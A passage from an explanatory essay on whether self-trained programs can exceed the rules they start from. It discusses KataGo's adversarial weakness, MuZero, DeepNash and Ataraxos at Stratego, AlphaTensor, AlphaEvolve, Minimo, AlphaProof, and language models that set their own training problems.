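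KataGo's errors could mean that learned play covers only part of what the rules imply. The rules determine whether a ring can escape, and KataGo applies them exactly whenever it searches, but it evaluates positions reliably only when they resemble those it trained on. In the terms used for Nim, KataGo isn't even a champion, since the adversary beats it from the normal starting position. Training on some kinds of ring didn't teach it a rule that covers the others, so it is doubtful that adding examples one kind at a time will ever be enough.

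On the more optimistic view, this is an ordinary gap that more varied training would close. Adding a tiny share of games to the training was enough to defeat the original adversary, and later attacks took more computation. The adversary that beat the 2022 network in 94% of games at 4,096 simulations had used about 1,200 GPU-days of training. Wang and colleagues guess from the trend in their results that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network might take 10,000 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle in their nine rounds was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

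The evidence doesn't yet decide between these views, because nobody has continued the rounds long enough to see whether the attacks run out. But neither view supports the axiom-ceiling argument. Wang and colleagues didn't know about the weakness until their adversary found it. The adversary started with random parameters and learned only by playing KataGo, which had itself started from random play. People designed the training and blocked the passing trick, but nobody told either program about rings. Both programs were trained on the rules of Go, and their games against each other exposed a mistake that KataGo had missed in tens of millions of games against itself.

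## MuZero and Stratego: planning without the rules and playing with hidden pieces

KataGo and its adversary learned from games that computers could generate by the million. This is possible because Go's rules are short and exact, and a program can apply them to any position almost instantly. Few tasks outside games are like this. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says "Games are a very, very unusual thing" and doubts that AlphaZero's ideas will carry over easily to other tasks.

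Bratko (2018), in *AlphaZero – What's Missing?*, argues that chess and Go are small worlds compared with many that scientists study, despite their enormous numbers of positions. Because the rules are simple and known, AlphaZero could generate almost unlimited training data. Bratko estimates that it played about 6.9 million games before it reached the level of the best human chess players. That is close to the 7.1 million games in the Mega Database, which covers the whole recorded history of chess, though he admits that the comparison is crude. In medicine, researchers have to wait for patients with the disease. Bratko also mentions a tracked robot that had to learn through physical trials because no simulation was accurate enough, so time and wear limited the number of attempts.

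The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had made a similar list in 2017, in an essay about AlphaGo. He pointed out that Go involves no chance, that players see the whole board and choose from a fixed set of moves, and that a game takes only about 200 moves. He also listed the perfect simulator, the quick and clear result, and the large collections of human games. AlphaGo Zero made the human games unnecessary a few months later. These are the conveniences that matter most here:

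- **Exact rules:** the program has a complete and correct account of what each move does.
- **Full information:** both players see everything about the position.
- **A perfect simulator:** the program can try any action as often as it likes and get the exact outcome.
- **Short episodes:** the result arrives after a few hundred moves at most.
- **An unambiguous result:** nobody can dispute who won.

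Someone who believes a machine cannot exceed its axioms could say that AlphaZero succeeded only because its axioms, the rules of the game, described its whole world. If so, a similar program should do badly when it has to plan without the rules or can't see all the pieces.

### MuZero's learned model

As *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) points out, AlphaZero's search depends on knowing exactly what the board will look like after each move. DeepMind's later program MuZero searches without this knowledge. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe how it learns its own model of a game and plans inside that. (*Nature* published the paper in 2020.)

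The model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function *h* turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or video frames, into an internal state *s*⁰, which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics function *g* takes an internal state and a possible move, and returns the next internal state and any points the move earns.
- The prediction function *f* takes an internal state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

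In symbols, for a series of imagined moves *a*¹, *a*² and so on:

*s*⁰ = *h*(observations)

(*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

(**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

To look ahead through, for example, a bishop move and a particular reply, MuZero applies *h* to the real position, then *g* once for each move, and finally *f* to evaluate the outcome. It never constructs the resulting board. The tree search is much like AlphaZero's, except that it stores internal states instead of positions.

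DeepMind trained the model on stretches of games that MuZero had already played. The program computed *s*⁰ from a real position, applied *g* for each of the next five moves, and compared its predictions at each step with what had happened. In the board games, the policy and value had the same targets as in AlphaZero. In video games, the model also predicted the points scored. Training adjusted all three functions together to reduce the prediction errors.

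MuZero's model has to keep only what helps it predict good moves, results and points, so its internal state doesn't have to describe the board. Many earlier programs with learned models tried to predict every pixel of the next image, and so used much of their capacity on details that don't affect the choice of move.

### What DeepMind withheld

Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is true of its search except at the first move, for which the game software gives the program a list of legal moves. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognize the end of the game. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead, so beyond that first move it can consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate. However, the network soon learns not to suggest moves that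 never occur in its games, and its training teaches it to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

Outside the search, the rules applied in full. The software carried out every move MuZero actually played, returned the new position and determined the winner. It could do this for as many games as DeepMind wanted. In the board games, MuZero trained on the most recent million games. The designers also used their knowledge of the rules to choose the inputs. In chess, for example, they gave the network the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly, presumably because of the 50-move rule.

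MuZero practised in a perfect simulator but could not use it to plan. The simulator gave it the exact result of each move it played, while AlphaZero could also use the simulator to get the results of hundreds of moves it searched but did not play.

This makes the axiom-ceiling argument hard to apply to MuZero, because whether the system is closed depends on where its boundary is drawn. The learner alone isn't closed, since it finds out from outside what its moves do, but the learner and the game software together are closed, and everything MuZero learned about what the moves do already followed from the rules. Dietterich's grandmaster raised the same problem. In either case, the search didn't have to deduce anything from exact axioms, because it planned with an approximation learned from examples.

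### MuZero's results

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although its network did less computation for each position in the search. Searches in training took about a tenth of a second, but the learned model also worked in much longer ones. With ten seconds per move, MuZero still played Go as well as a program searching with the real rules.

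DeepMind also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, giving it only the screen images, its own past actions and the score. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, its median score was 2,041%. It beat R2D2, the best earlier program, in 42 of the games. More search helped much less than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations, perhaps because MuZero's learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

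MuZero did worse than the human testers in six of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, probably because a player has to get past a long series of obstacles before earning any points. A program that never scores gets no feedback on which of its actions were good.

MuZero also needed a huge amount of practice. The main version trained on 20 billion frames of each game, which would take more than ten years to play at normal speed. Another version went back over its old games with the improved network. It reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, which would still be a lot for a physical robot.

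### What hidden pieces change

MuZero could see the whole board in chess, shogi and Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method doesn't directly address games like poker. Stratego is a harder test of hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and remove the weaker one. Ranks run from the 10 down to the Scout (a 2) and the Spy, which is the weakest but captures the 10 if it attacks first.

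A poker player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways. The two players together can arrange their pieces in about 10^66 ways, a figure that *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly gives for each player. The paper puts the size of the whole game tree at 10^535, compared with 10^360 for Go.

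The rules of Stratego are as complete as those of chess, but they no longer give each move a value of its own. Suppose Blue has an unknown piece near Red's 8, and it is equally likely to be the 10 or a Scout. Blue can chase the 8 or leave it alone, which is worth 0. If Blue chases, Red can retreat or attack the unknown piece. The payoffs to Blue, which are invented for this example, are:

| Blue chases with | Red retreats | Red attacks |
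|---|---|---|
| The 10 | +1 | +2 |
| A Scout | +1 | −1 |

Blue should always chase with the 10. If Blue never chases with the Scout, a chasing piece must be the 10, so Red retreats and Blue averages 0.5. If Blue always chases with the Scout, Red does better by attacking, and Blue again averages 0.5. But if Blue chases with the Scout half the time, two thirds of the chasing pieces are 10s. Red then loses an average of 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 1 = 1 by attacking, the same as by retreating, and Blue averages 0.75 whatever Red does.

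So the value of the Scout's chase depends on how often Blue would have chased with a different piece, and you can't work it out by looking ahead from the current position. The best frequency, one half, still follows from the payoffs and the odds, but the program has to learn a set of probabilities that work together, not just one good move for each position.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. Equilibrium play replaces perfect play as the upper limit set by the rules.

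Ordinary self-play may never settle at this equilibrium. If Red always attacks, Blue learns to stop bluffing. Red then learns to retreat, so Blue starts bluffing again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

### DeepNash

Programs had already beaten top players at StarCraft and Dota, video games in which much of the map is hidden. But according to Perolat and colleagues, the designers of those programs had stabilized training with human games, extra rewards for useful behaviour, or opponents drawn from earlier versions of the program. DeepMind wanted a method for Stratego with a better theoretical basis. Its program DeepNash learned without human games and used no search, because the available search methods couldn't handle so many possible arrangements of the pieces.

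DeepNash prevents the circling by changing the rewards. It keeps a reference policy, π_ref, and subtracts a penalty from the reward for an action *a* that the current policy π chooses more often than the reference does:

*r*′ = *r* − *η* log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)) + the opponent's penalty

The constant *η* sets the strength of the penalty. With this change, learning in simple games settles at a single point instead of circling. That point isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the program makes it the new reference policy and repeats the process.

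Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. If the reference policy for both players is 99.9% heads and *η* is 0.2, the first round settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. The next two rounds give about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%. The process has been proven to reach an equilibrium in small games like this, but in Stratego a neural network only approximates each step.

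In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong players on the website Gravon and won 42, which put it third in the site's all-time rankings. It learned to arrange its pieces unpredictably and to bluff. In one game it chased an 8 with a Scout as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent tried to capture it with the Spy and lost the Spy. DeepNash also passed up captures that would have revealed a strong piece. In one position it estimated its chance of winning at about 70% even though it was behind in material.

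The phrase "from scratch" understates how much people helped. DeepMind added a step that filtered out unlikely moves and obvious mistakes during play. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, looked for weaknesses in successive versions so the team could improve the program.

### Ataraxos

Human players remained better than DeepNash at Stratego. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws.

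| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 5 billion | 163 million |
| Training cost | about 500 times as much | a few thousand dollars |
| Search during play | none | 1,000 continuations, 40 moves deep |
| Main result against people | third on Gravon | 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half |

Ataraxos also trains with penalties that grow as its choices of setups and moves become less random. It starts with strong penalties and large updates, and later reduces both. Sokota and colleagues found that if they relaxed the penalties too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and easy to exploit, while if they relaxed them too slowly, it never became strong.

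They also found a way to search. After training, they used positions from the finished program's own games to train a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During play, this network produces many plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces. Ataraxos plays out each candidate move under these arrangements, with its own policy choosing the moves for both sides, and averages its estimates of the resulting positions. It then adjusts its probabilities slightly towards the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. The search takes little more than a second per move.

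Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses between games. This makes the margin more impressive, especially because strong players need to take risks in Stratego and usually win by narrow margins. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. But even 20 games against an expert are a much weaker test than training an adversary against the program, which is how Wang and colleagues found KataGo's trouble with rings.

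The same techniques produced strong programs for a shorter form of Stratego, the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, and Hanabi, in which the players cooperate. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar success in an online strategy game that hides part of the map. The program trained for a week on four graphics cards, with only wins and losses as rewards, and then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

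Stratego also weakens the case that learning requires short episodes. Ataraxos's self-play games averaged nearly 1,300 moves, several times the length of a typical game of Go, and the program still learned from the final result.

### Practice in an inexact world

All of these programs practised in software that applied the real rules. The simulator that Sokota and colleagues wrote for Stratego can process around ten million moves a second, and the one for Generals.io runs at over 40 million frames a second. The simulator also records where every piece is, so the network's guesses about hidden pieces can be checked against the truth. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

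For many physical tasks, nobody can write an exact simulator. Chelsea Finn, who was then training robot arms at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that simulations provide the basic physics but miss the details of how surfaces touch, so a robot needs real experience to learn to screw on a bottle cap. One way around this problem is to train in many inexact simulations. OpenAI's *Generalizing from simulation* describes robot controllers that practised while the friction, delays and sensor errors varied at random. The controllers then worked on physical robots. The tasks were simple, but the result suggests that a simulator can be wrong in many details and still be useful.

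A program can also learn the simulator from recordings. In 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap did this for the video game Minecraft with a program called Dreamer 4. They trained a network on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play until it could generate the next images in response to mouse and keyboard actions. The program first learned to imitate the recorded players, then practised by trial and error inside the generated version of the game, without playing the real one.

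The researchers then tested the program in the real game, where finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 actions. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine a diamond, in nearly 30% of games and got a diamond in fewer than 1%. Some skill therefore carried over from a learned world to the real task, even over a very long sequence of actions, but the program was far from superhuman. It also learned from people, so its results are not evidence that a machine could have reached this level by itself.

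### Which conveniences are dispensable

| Program | Search uses the exact rules | Hidden information | Practised in the exact game | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | yes | no | yes | superhuman |
| MuZero (board games) | only for the first move | no | yes | superhuman |
| DeepNash | no search | yes | yes | human expert |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | yes | yes | yes | superhuman |
| Dreamer 4 | no | yes | no | below skilled players |

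A program can search without the rules, and it can play without full information if its designers change the method. It can also handle long games, though these become a problem when, as in Montezuma's Revenge, the learner almost never succeeds by chance. But every superhuman program in the table had unlimited practice in an exact copy of the task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that there was a huge difference between a perfect model and a learned one, especially when reality is complex. MuZero narrowed that difference for planning in Go, but it learned its model from as many games as it needed, all played under the exact rules.

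All of these programs also relied on an unambiguous measure of success. Board games have winners, Atari games have scores, and even in Minecraft a program either has a diamond or doesn't. Quanta Magazine contrasts this with a self-driving car, which has to get its passenger to the right place while obeying the law and giving proper weight to human life. People have to turn those aims into something a program can maximize, and they can get it wrong. One example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. According to Domingos, Tay learned that racist insults got the most engagement, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. More practice would not have fixed this, because Tay was already doing well by the measure Microsoft had chosen.

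## Algorithm discovery and formal proof: exact checking outside games

Mathematics is one of the few subjects outside games in which a computer can check exactly whether an attempt has succeeded. It also has axioms in the literal sense, so if a machine cannot exceed what it starts with, that limit should be visible in mathematics.

### Proof assistants and game engines

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Proofs in Lean, one of the most widely used proof assistants, rely on the built-in rules of its logic and three standard axioms. A small core program called the kernel checks every step. Lean is therefore a verifier, a procedure that mechanically checks whether an answer is correct.

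Proving a theorem in Lean is much like playing a game. The position consists of the statements still to be proved and the assumptions available. Each move applies a rule or a known theorem, and Lean either works out the new position or rejects the move. For example, to prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", you assume "A and B", split the goal into B and A, and get each from the assumption. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

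But chess always begins from the same position, while mathematics has endlessly many statements to try, and the axioms don't indicate which are worth proving. There is also no opponent to match the difficulty to the learner's strength, and a statement picked at random may be trivial, false or hopelessly difficult. A random game of Go still has a winner, but random steps in Lean hardly ever prove the intended statement, so an untrained program gets little feedback except that it ran out of time. MuZero had the same problem with Montezuma's Revenge.

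The search for a proof may never end. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length, and it will eventually reach a proof of a given statement if one exists. If none exists, the program runs for ever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether a proof exists. So no computable formula can limit the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the length of the theorem, because a program could then settle any statement by trying every proof up to that limit. Chess on an *n*-by-*n* board requires exponential time, but that time does have a computable limit.

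### AlphaTensor

DeepMind avoided most of these difficulties by picking a mathematical problem with a fixed starting point and a natural score. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that looks for fast ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers.

The usual method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but needs more additions. The saving compounds because the entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 blocks, so Strassen's method handles it with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Multiplying large blocks takes far more arithmetic than adding them, so saving a multiplication outweighs the extra additions.

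A smaller problem shows how an algorithm can use fewer multiplications. The product of *a* + *bx* and *c* + *dx* is *ac* + (*ad* + *bc*)*x* + *bdx*². Calculating the coefficients directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough because *ad* + *bc* equals (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*, which reuses *ac* and *bd*.

Fawzi and colleagues turned the search for such tricks into a single-player game, TensorGame. The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers (a tensor) that records which products still have to go into which part of the answer. In each move, the player picks a combination of entries from the first input and a combination from the second, multiplies them, chooses where the result goes, and subtracts it from the board. The aim is to clear the board in as few moves as possible. For the small problem, a perfect game looks like this:

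| Move | Constant part | *x* part | *x*² part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *ac* | *ad* + *bc* | *bd* |
| Put (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) in the *x* part | *ac* | −*ac* − *bd* | *bd* |
| Put *ac* in the constant part and −*ac* in the *x* part | 0 | −*bd* | *bd* |
| Put *bd* in the *x*² part and −*bd* in the *x* part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any game that ends with an empty board gives a correct algorithm, and the number of moves is the number of multiplications the algorithm uses. The player loses one point per move. A player who runs out of moves loses further points, based on an estimate of how many more moves the leftover board would take, so a near miss scores better than an attempt that was far from finishing.

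The game usually has more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, too many to list, so AlphaTensor's network suggests a sample of them to the tree search. The network learned from its own games and from five million puzzles that DeepMind generated backwards, by adding up random moves to get a starting board. Neither source contained a human algorithm, and training on both worked much better than training on either alone, even though the random boards don't resemble matrix multiplication.

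AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and found algorithms that improve on it. The best known of these multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. This was the first improvement on Strassen's method for that size in 50 years. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor still needed 49 multiplications for that size, but it reduced the number needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76.

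AlphaTensor is the closest parallel to AlphaZero's result outside board games. People chose the representation, the symmetries to exploit and the coefficients that moves could use (whole numbers from −2 to 2 in ordinary arithmetic), but they could not have supplied the 47-step algorithm because nobody knew it. AlphaTensor was not close to a ceiling either, since two researchers in Austria used a conventional computer search to improve one of its algorithms further within three days of its publication, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*.

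### AlphaEvolve and the exponent

Three years later, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented a system of the same name that doesn't play a game. A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores it. Language models read some of the earlier programs and their scores and propose changes to the code. The system then runs the new versions, scores them, and stores the promising ones to build on.

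DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve a standard method for finding matrix multiplication algorithms, and AlphaEvolve rewrote the method. The improved search beat the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. It found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49, which had been beaten before only in arithmetic modulo 2. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) achieved the same count without complex numbers. Later versions work in any number system that allows halving. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, reduced the rounding errors, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the additions and other simple operations to 204.

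The method depends on an automated scoring function, which rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. The function also has to measure the right thing. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number *n* but scored it only on perfect squares. It found the best construction for all the squares, sometimes without finding the principle that explains why it works. For other values of *n*, its answers were only occasionally the best.

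Multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes roughly *n*^ω steps, and Strassen's method showed that the exponent ω is below 2.81. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve contributed about two fifths of this tiny gain, and the rest came from improvements the researchers had made beforehand. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that an OpenAI model lowered the bound to 9/4, or 2.25, in October.

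### Speeding up the training of Gemini

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains its language model Gemini. AlphaEvolve itself uses versions of Gemini to propose changes. Training consists largely of multiplying huge matrices, which the chips do in smaller tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices and on hardware details. Engineers had written rules for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve looked for better ones. Novikov and colleagues scored each candidate rule by its running time on real chips, using half of a collection of typical matrix sizes and keeping the other half for testing. The new rule made these operations 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days rather than the months engineers had needed for such work.

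This is a small case of an AI system improving the process that produces it. A 1% saving is probably too little to make the next model noticeably better at finding savings, so the gain doesn't compound much. Changing the tile size can't make the answer wrong, but only a measurement on a physical chip shows whether it speeds up the computation, so the system isn't closed either.

### Minimo

AlphaTensor had a single type of problem to solve. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a program could begin with only the axioms of a subject and find its own problems. They tried their program, Minimo, in three subjects: propositional logic, the arithmetic of whole numbers, and group theory, which studies operations that can be undone.

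Minimo uses one neural network both to propose conjectures and to guide a tree search for their proofs. The network starts out random, so the program allows it only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. In each of five rounds, the program generates 200 conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains the network on the results. It rates a proved conjecture as harder if the network had given the steps of its proof a low probability, then has the network generate more conjectures like the hardest tenth. Generating harder conjectures takes the place of playing an opponent, since what counts as hard changes as the network improves.

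At first Minimo could prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, which left it little to learn from. Poesia and colleagues solved this by having it learn from failed proof attempts too. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but Minimo may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and it can train on that proof as if it had been the goal. Without this step, Minimo's conjectures became easy and didn't get harder again.

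With it, the proofs became longer in all three subjects:

| | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Longer proofs could just mean more long-winded conjectures, so the team also tested Minimo on theorems that Minimo had not chosen itself: 35 from a classic logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten from an online game that teaches Lean. It proved more of them after each round. Only the final version proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

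So a program can improve at mathematics from the axioms alone, though these are exercises for beginners. The main obstacle is that Minimo can't use a theorem it has already proved as a step in a later proof, and proofs without such lemmas can be exponentially longer. Its conjectures became more long-winded. No mathematician would care about the group theory conjecture with the longest proof, which is that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), where *e* is the element that leaves everything unchanged.

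Lenat's AM could pick out interesting concepts but proved nothing, whereas Minimo proves what it proposes but measures a theorem's interest only by its difficulty. Poesia and colleagues regard the need to choose goals as the crucial difference between mathematics and board games. Language models that set their own tasks also have to make this choice.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof combines AlphaZero's kind of learning with a great deal of human mathematics. Its network trained first on ordinary text and computer code, then on proofs that people had written in Lean. Its practice problems also came from people. A system based on Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them variants of the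 same problem. Not every translation needs to be faithful, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, and Lean checks the result in the same way.

AlphaProof can also learn while attempting a problem. When it gets stuck, it generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and trains on those it can solve. These give it increasingly difficult exercises that lead towards the original problem, much as self-play provides increasingly strong opponents.

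Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest in the competition. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

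AlphaProof's results are far beyond Minimo's, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from human mathematics. AlphaProof also had vastly more computation and could use the theorems in Lean's library. Human writing made some proofs much easier to find, but it can't have enlarged the set of statements that follow from Lean's axioms.

### The proofs of late 2026

A program that searches for algorithms can prove that one exists by finding it, but its failure to find a better one doesn't prove that there isn't one. For multiplying 3-by-3 matrices, the best algorithms AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve found use 23 multiplications, the number Julian Laderman had reached in 1976. These results leave open whether 22 would be enough.

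In the autumn of 2026, Rudich and Rousseau proved in Lean that multiplying two 3x3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 needs at least 22 multiplications (*Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, 2026). Weeks later, Tomar proved that the minimum is 23, both in arithmetic modulo 2 and for all methods of this type with whole-number coefficients (*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, 2026). If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be anywhere from 19 to 23.

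Tomar chose the question and used AI tools to find the proof and write the programs and the Lean code. Any algorithm with 22 multiplications would use 22 combinations of entries from the first matrix. The proof lists the sets of combinations that could work, treating symmetrical sets as the same. This leaves about 75 million, and an exhaustive search shows that none can be completed into an algorithm.

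In the first version of the proof, Lean's kernel accepted the output of compiled programs for the largest computations instead of checking those computations itself. Tomar showed with a toy example that this could allow a file left over from an earlier build to make Lean accept a contradiction. So Tomar produced a second version in which the kernel checks everything. This version took about 530,000 processor-hours, or 60 years on a single processor, and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

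On November 24, OpenAI posted a proof that ω is at least 9/4, which combined with the October result makes it exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page paper with a computer-checked proof of part of the argument. Many experts had been confident that ω was 2. Aaronson had doubted this, but had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. In the same month, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

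The models behind these proofs had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including most of the mathematics a specialist would read, so unlike AlphaZero and Minimo, they are not evidence of what a program can do from the rules alone. They are very good evidence about search, because people who had also read the literature had worked on the exponent since the late 1960s, and the answer followed from the usual axioms all along.

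### Statements that the axioms leave open

Some statements don't follow from the axioms, and neither do their negations. The most famous is the continuum hypothesis. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor showed that a line has more points than there are whole numbers, although both are infinite. The hypothesis is that no set has a size between the two.

Assuming the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that they cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Each described a mathematical universe in which all the axioms hold, and the hypothesis is true in Gödel's and false in Cohen's. Anything the axioms prove must be true in both universes, so they can't settle the hypothesis, and Lean's axioms don't settle it either.

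The axiom-ceiling argument is right about statements that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. More computation, a better network or a cleverer search won't produce a proof, just as the database program MRS could never have worked out whether Homer was mortal. A proof requires a new axiom, and the old ones don't determine which one to add. Mathematicians are in the same position, and they have proposed new axioms that decide the continuum hypothesis in opposite ways.

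Gaps like this are unavoidable. If a program could list axioms that settled every statement of arithmetic, it could always find the right answer by going through the proofs until it reached either the statement or its negation. No program can do that, so any consistent axioms that cover arithmetic and that a program can list must leave some statements open. Chaitin's theorem about complex strings gives further examples.

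One of the open statements is that the axioms are consistent. Anyone who trusts the axioms has good reason to believe this too, and adding it as a new axiom makes more theorems provable. The stronger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so the step can be repeated. A machine could be built to do this, but its axioms would no longer be fixed, and each addition would rest on trust rather than deduction.

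None of this explains where the programs in this section stopped. Kleene's theorems have short proofs, including the ones Minimo missed, and contestants solved both of the Olympiad problems that AlphaProof did not. For 3-by-3 matrices modulo 2, the axioms certainly decide whether 22 multiplications are enough, because there are only finitely many possible algorithms of that length and a proof could go through them one by one. But there are about 10^179 ways to write down the 22 multiplications, more than there are legal positions in Go, so the difficulty was to find a proof that skips nearly all of them.

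It is harder to be sure about open problems. The usual axioms might not determine whether P equals NP, although few researchers expect this. A program's failure to find a proof wouldn't show whether none exists or the search stopped too early.

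## Language models that train on problems they set themselves

AlphaZero did not have to choose its own problems, because every game started from the same position against an opponent about as strong as itself. Minimo invented its own conjectures but did not get beyond beginners' exercises. Researchers have since tried the same loop with large language models, which start with far more knowledge and can write problems in ordinary language or code.

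### What a closed system needs

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability under three conditions:

- **Feedback:** the agent gets a signal that carries enough information to learn from and agrees with what we actually want.
- **Coverage:** the experience it generates includes every kind of situation on which we will judge it.
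- **Capacity:** it has enough memory and computation.

In this picture, an observer outside the system judges whether the agent is improving. The observer can't pass that judgement to the agent, because then the system wouldn't be closed. The agent has to learn from a substitute inside the system, and if the substitute differs from the observer's standard, the agent can improve by one and get worse by the other. Coverage is a separate requirement because even a substitute that matches the observer's standard perfectly doesn't ensure that the agent will ever try the behaviour that would score well.

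Go meets the first condition exactly, since the rules determine who won and winning is what the observer cares about. It meets the second less well, as KataGo's trouble with rings shows. Schaul expects capacity to be a temporary obstacle because computing power keeps growing and simple methods have tended to work at scale. Nim is a reason for caution, since a network that could in principle represent the winning rule still didn't find it.

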